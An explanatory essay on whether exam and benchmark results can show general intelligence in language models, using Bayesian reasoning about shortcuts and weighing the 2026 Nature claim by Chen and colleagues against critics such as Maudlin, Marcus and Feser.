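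A weakness of this comparison is that the 470 people differ in personality, while the 100 sets of answers came from one model and differed only through random sampling. There may have been hardly any variation in the model's open-mindedness for the item to detect. Comparing different models avoids this problem. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) compared models' scores on human tests of sexism, racism and morality with their behaviour in related tasks. Reynolds reports that the models' ranking by test score did not match their ranking by behaviour, and that for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions.

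Those are tests of attitudes, but exams have a similar problem. An exam tests a small part of what a professional needs to know, on the assumption that people who know that part usually know the rest. Nobody has to test whether a law graduate knows that a cited case must exist. A model can pass the bar exam and still cite cases that don't exist. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had made up.

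Exams also rely on people making familiar mistakes. A few subtraction problems will catch a child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger, and a few more will reveal most of the other faulty rules that children use. A machine with a fault that no child has could pass them all. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a human benchmark is valid for a model only if the model misunderstands things as people do, and reports that models often answered the key questions about a concept correctly but then failed to apply it. In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) compared how 18 models and people answered real exam questions, and found only weak correlations.

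People tend to overlook these differences when they decide how to use a model. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of how people judged a model's chances on one question after seeing it answer another. People's expectations followed consistent patterns, but the models' performance did not always match them. When the stakes were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to trust them with. The models are old, but people presumably still judge machines as they would judge a person.

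### How much a pass should change one's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how strongly a pass supports an ability. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a system has a general ability, which would carry over to unfamiliar problems of the same kind, or that it relies on a shortcut. A system with the ability passes the test 90% of the time, and one with the shortcut passes 60% of the time. After a pass, the probability of the ability is:

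(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60

The tester has learned very little. If the tester writes new items on which the shortcut works only 5% of the time, the probability after a pass becomes 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.025), or about 0.95.

| Items | Passes with the ability | Passes with the shortcut | Probability of the ability after a pass | Probability after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
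| Familiar | 90% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| New | 90% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.10 |

The new items are better evidence only because the shortcut fails on them, and they are no harder for a system that has the ability. A test that is harder both for systems with the ability and for systems that rely on the shortcut, such as one with more obscure facts, need not be more informative.

Repeating a weak test adds less evidence than it appears to, because a shortcut that works on one exam will probably work on similar exams. If the results were independent, ten passes on familiar items would multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times and bring the probability to 0.98. But if a system always passed or failed all ten together, ten passes would provide no more evidence than one, and the probability would stay at 0.60.

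The conclusion also depends on the starting probability. A sceptic who gives the ability a probability of 0.10 would move to 0.14 after a pass on familiar items, but to 0.67 after a pass on new ones. Two people who start with different probabilities can therefore both reason correctly from the same exam result and still disagree, though a pass on new items would bring them closer together.

These numbers are invented, and real cases have more than two possibilities. For example, a system might have a collection of narrow methods that cover the new items and nothing beyond them. Even the 0.95 applies only to the tested ability. If a system with that ability had an 80% chance of having a wide range of others, and a system with that range had an 80% chance of being generally intelligent, the probability that all three were true would be 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.61. *The Benchmarking Epistemology*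 (2025) also argues, without using numbers, that more general inferences need more evidence.

### Failing to work as people do

Evidence that a system uses a shortcut lowers the probability that it has the ability, but evidence that it merely works differently from people does not necessarily do so. For example, the 0.95 probability that the system has the ability after a pass on new items can be divided equally between a human-like process and a different process that is just as general. Each then has a probability of 0.475, and the shortcut has the remaining 0.05. Suppose a certain pattern of errors appears in 90% of systems with the human-like process and 10% of all others.

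If the pattern is absent, the probability of a human-like process falls from 0.475 to 0.09. The probability of the general ability falls only from 0.95 to 0.91, because the other general process becomes much more likely. If a shortcut learned from human text showed human errors 60% of the time, the absence of those errors would even raise the probability of the ability slightly, to 0.96. Treating every departure from the human process as a defect would therefore be anthropocentric bias.

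### The argument in *Nature*

The best-known argument that AI already has general intelligence appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answered their own question with yes. The four authors, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, work across philosophy, linguistics and computer science. Their argument has these steps:

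1. People have general intelligence, although nobody can do everything and everyone makes mistakes.
2. A system has general intelligence if its cognitive abilities have enough breadth and depth, and clear cases such as people show how much is enough.
3. We credit other people with general intelligence because of their behaviour, conversation and problem solving, without looking inside their heads.
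4. The same kind of evidence should count for a machine.
5. Current language models hold conversations as people do, and solve problems at an expert level in many fields.
6. General intelligence explains this performance better than any alternative does.
7. Therefore current language models have general intelligence.

Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California San Diego, describes three tiers of evidence for general intelligence in Chen and colleagues' article. The lowest is passing Turing's test. The second is expert achievement, such as an olympiad gold medal or PhD-level problem solving. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which Chen and colleagues don't require because hardly anyone achieves it. They hold that leading models have already reached the two lower tiers.

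They also use comparisons to answer several objections. To the objection that models state falsehoods confidently, they reply that people have false memories. They compare models' lack of bodies to Stephen Hawking's physical limitations, which did not make him less intelligent. They argue that a model can be intelligent even if it acts only when asked, as would an oracle that answered every question correctly. They also argue that needing far more data than children do does not make a model less intelligent, because a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as an equally strong player who took one.

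The chess reply works if intelligence is what a system can do once it has learned, but not if it is how efficiently a system acquires skills, as Chollet defines it, because the player who needed one year learned faster. Chen and colleagues need their own definition to answer this objection, so they can't also use the reply to argue for that definition.

The fourth step, that the same evidence should count for a machine, is the most doubtful. Commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin pointed out that when we judge people by their behaviour, we also know that they are people. Maudlin argues that knowing someone has a human brain is relevant even though nobody yet understands how brains produce intelligent behaviour. We call others intelligent, he argues, when we have good reason to think they do something similar enough to what we do.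 Someone who can recognise fruit at a glance in a shop should look more closely after learning that the shop also sells convincing wax fruit. Maudlin considers using such background knowledge ordinary good reasoning rather than a bias.

Maudlin is right about this, and measurement invariance is the same requirement in statistical terms. But what we know about machines mainly affects the starting odds that a machine is intelligent and the chance that a shortcut would pass the test, and neither rules out stronger evidence. Maudlin denies that output alone could be enough, because a lookup table could produce the same output. Like Block's argument, this refutes a definition of intelligence as behaviour, but not a claim about actual machines, which are far too small to hold the table.

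*AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature* (Vannacci, 2026), argues that, unlike people, language models are not black boxes, because engineers know that they work by predicting text, and this explains their behaviour without any need for intelligence. However, knowing what training rewards does not tell engineers how the trained model solves a problem. They knew that Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted text long before anyone discovered that it added numbers along two separate paths. Vannacci would accept that a machine is intelligent only if its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour. No machine that runs as programmed could meet this condition, and neither could people once neuroscience was complete.

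### Success without generality

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply on Gary Marcus's website, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus attack the fifth and sixth steps, which concern how well models perform and what explains their performance. They argue that success on benchmarks does not entail general intelligence, because benchmarks isolate narrow skills and companies can train models on similar material. They also accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the term AGI, which originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones.

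Similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, including ones they had never seen, but nobody concludes from this that pigeons reason flexibly. In a more recent study, language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings as people did. But when there was little evidence, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models gave confident verdicts.

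The pigeons are a good example of how an ability can carry over to new items but not to other abilities. The news study gives weaker support for looking beyond behaviour, because confidence is part of a system's output. A performance-based test would have found the difference if it had scored confidence as well as the final rating.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right that a pass does not entail generality, but Chen and colleagues need only the weaker claim that generality is the best explanation of many passes together. They stress that no single test is decisive and that evidence accumulates. They also object to critics who, each time a model succeeds, predict failure on something slightly harder. This objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to critics who set their standard in advance, as Marcus and Miles Brundage did with a list of ten very different tasks. They would take success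 on eight as strong evidence of generality.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how likely a system without general intelligence would be to pass the tests. Neither side estimates this likelihood. Adding varied new tasks would lower it, but adding more exams like those the models have already passed would not.

### What intelligence is and how to detect it

The philosopher Edward Feser (2026) argues in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* that what intelligence is and how we can detect it are separate questions, and that Chen and colleagues answer neither. He argues that defining intelligence by "cognitive" tasks is circular if cognitive tasks are those that require intelligence. Defining it by success at mathematics or language is like defining gold as a yellow metal, because pyrite would also qualify. Feser defines intelligence as the capacity to form abstract concepts,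 combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another. This capacity enables people to do mathematics, but it is not the same thing as success at mathematics.

The distinction is sound, and Block's argument also depends on it, since a lookup table can show every sign of intelligence without having any. Chen and colleagues offer a partial answer. They say they can recognise clear cases without a precise boundary, as people do with many concepts. They work out what general intelligence requires by comparing clear cases, such as an individual person, who has it, and a pocket calculator, which doesn't. They also hold that intelligence is a functional property, which different materials can support. People could identify gold before they knew its chemistry, but they could also mistake pyrite for it, and clear cases can't settle whether an unfamiliar case is genuine.

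Feser also holds that we already know AI only simulates intelligence. Stage magicians will never perform real magic, however good their tricks become, because they use sleight of hand. Similarly, in Feser's view, computers will never really think, because they respond to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning.

This comparison is circular. We know that sleight of hand is not magic because magic, by definition, would have to work in some other way. The dispute here, as with Searle's Chinese room, is over whether processing symbols by their form can amount to thinking. If Feser is right, neither an exam nor a process-based test could show that a computer is intelligent.

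### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. Both also have a commercial interest in the claim.

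Without a definition of general intelligence, the same evidence supports several verdicts on whether an AI has it. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026) quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models because they could attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach, another researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first. Agüera y Arcas's criterion is breadth and Bach's is efficient learning, so a new model could satisfy one of them without changing the other's view.

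GPT-6 Astra's scores vary widely across benchmarks. According to AGI Society, OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The FrontierMath score doesn't show that the model matches people at everything else. People might score even lower than the model on the other two tests, so those results don't show that it falls short of them. ARC Prize itself warned against treating near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI.

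Within days, OpenAI also released a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had produced the proof and that the company had then used GPT-6 Astra to formalise and verify it. AGI Society noted that the proof was still subject to independent scrutiny. It rightly treats the proof, even if correct, as an achievement of the internal model, not of GPT-6 Astra. Combining achievements from different models can produce a description of general intelligence that fits none of them.

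The events of 2026 test the dispute in *Nature* better than they test the September announcements. Chen and colleagues used the common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". A month after their article appeared, no leading model scored above 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions. Learning an unfamiliar game by playing it is close to the centre of what people mean by general intelligence, so their claim about the models of February 2026 looks premature, even though they could answer that nobody has to be good at everything.

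Six months later, GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score when it could keep its reasoning between moves. Quattrociocchi and colleagues had described current systems as brittle in unfamiliar conditions and weak at reasoning over many steps. That description no longer fits the leading models' performance on these games. Their general point still holds, because success at games does not necessarily carry over to tasks such as running a hospital ward.

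### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

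The proof is correct regardless of how Claude and Alpöge found it, so a mathematician who wants to use the theorem has no reason to ask whether Claude reasons like a person. The process matters only for drawing conclusions about Claude.

Nobody had proved the hypothesis before, so Claude can't have looked up the proof. It can't have found the proof by blind trial and error either, even with a computer to check each attempt. If every line of a 1,000-line proof could take just two forms, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, versions to try, and this proof is far longer. Claude must have had some way of choosing promising steps, which is strong evidence of mathematical ability, whether or not Claude resembles people.

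Quattrociocchi and colleagues had played down earlier AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, arguing that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them, and that the models mostly searched through and recombined known techniques. Lack of attention can't explain success on the most famous problem in mathematics. Recombination might be part of the explanation, but mathematicians also build proofs from known techniques, and people don't discount their work for it.

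The proof supports much less about general intelligence. It belongs in the highest of Chen and colleagues' tiers, but in only one field. Mathematics is also unusual because a system can use a computer to check whether each step is valid, which a doctor or negotiator cannot do. The achievement is also partly Alpöge's, since by his own account he guided the approach until Claude got far ahead of him near the end. Feser could accept every line of the proof and still say that Claude only simulates reasoning, so no performance bears on that part of his view.

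### General relativity from the physics of 1911

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed a test that deals with prior exposure. Testers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915 (*'It's Soon'*, The Free Press Journal, October 2026).

The test resembles the new items in the probability example, since a system can't retrieve a theory that its training data doesn't contain. The system must also work out what a better theory of gravity should look like, as Einstein did. Proving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't require a similar step, because Bernhard Riemann had already stated exactly what needed proving. Testers could still check the result objectively, for example by seeing whether the theory accounts for the small drift in Mercury's orbit, about 43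 arcseconds per century, that astronomers already knew Newton's theory could not explain.

Running the test fairly would be difficult. One misdated later textbook could reveal the answer. Testers who know the theory could also give unintended hints, as Clever Hans's questioners did, for example by asking about curved space instead of asking for a theory of gravity. Einstein had already published some of the central ideas by 1911, including the link between gravity and acceleration, so the system would be completing work that someone else had begun.

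A pass would be excellent evidence of scientific creativity, but it would not show whether the system reached the theory as Einstein did, or whether it could do anything outside physics. A fail would be little evidence that a system lacks general intelligence, since almost everyone who has general intelligence would fail this test. A system might also fail for lack of training text, because much less text survives from before 1911 than today's models learn from.

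### Four outcomes

A system can pass or fail a performance test and, separately, a process test of whether it works as people do. The table assumes that both tests are well designed and cover the same tasks. BUGGY, a program that makes the same subtraction mistakes as children, fails on performance but passes on process, and a calculator that works in binary does the reverse.

| Performance | Human-like process | Usefulness | Reliability on new tasks | General ability | Human-likeness |
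|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Supported for tasks like those on the test | Some support where people with the same score would also cope | Supported only across the range of abilities on the test | Supported in process, and in outputs if the errors also match |
| Pass | Fail | Supported for tasks like those on the test | Depends on the process: a shortcut counts against it, but another sound method does not | Supported if the system passes varied new items that a shortcut would fail | Process differs from people's, though outputs may look alike |
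| Fail | Pass | Poor at the task, but may help to explain or predict people's mistakes | Not supported, though its errors may be predictable | Not supported, but one failure is weak evidence against it because people fail too | Supported in process on these tasks |
| Fail | Fail | Not supported | Not supported | Not supported, unless the test conditions hid an ability | Not supported |
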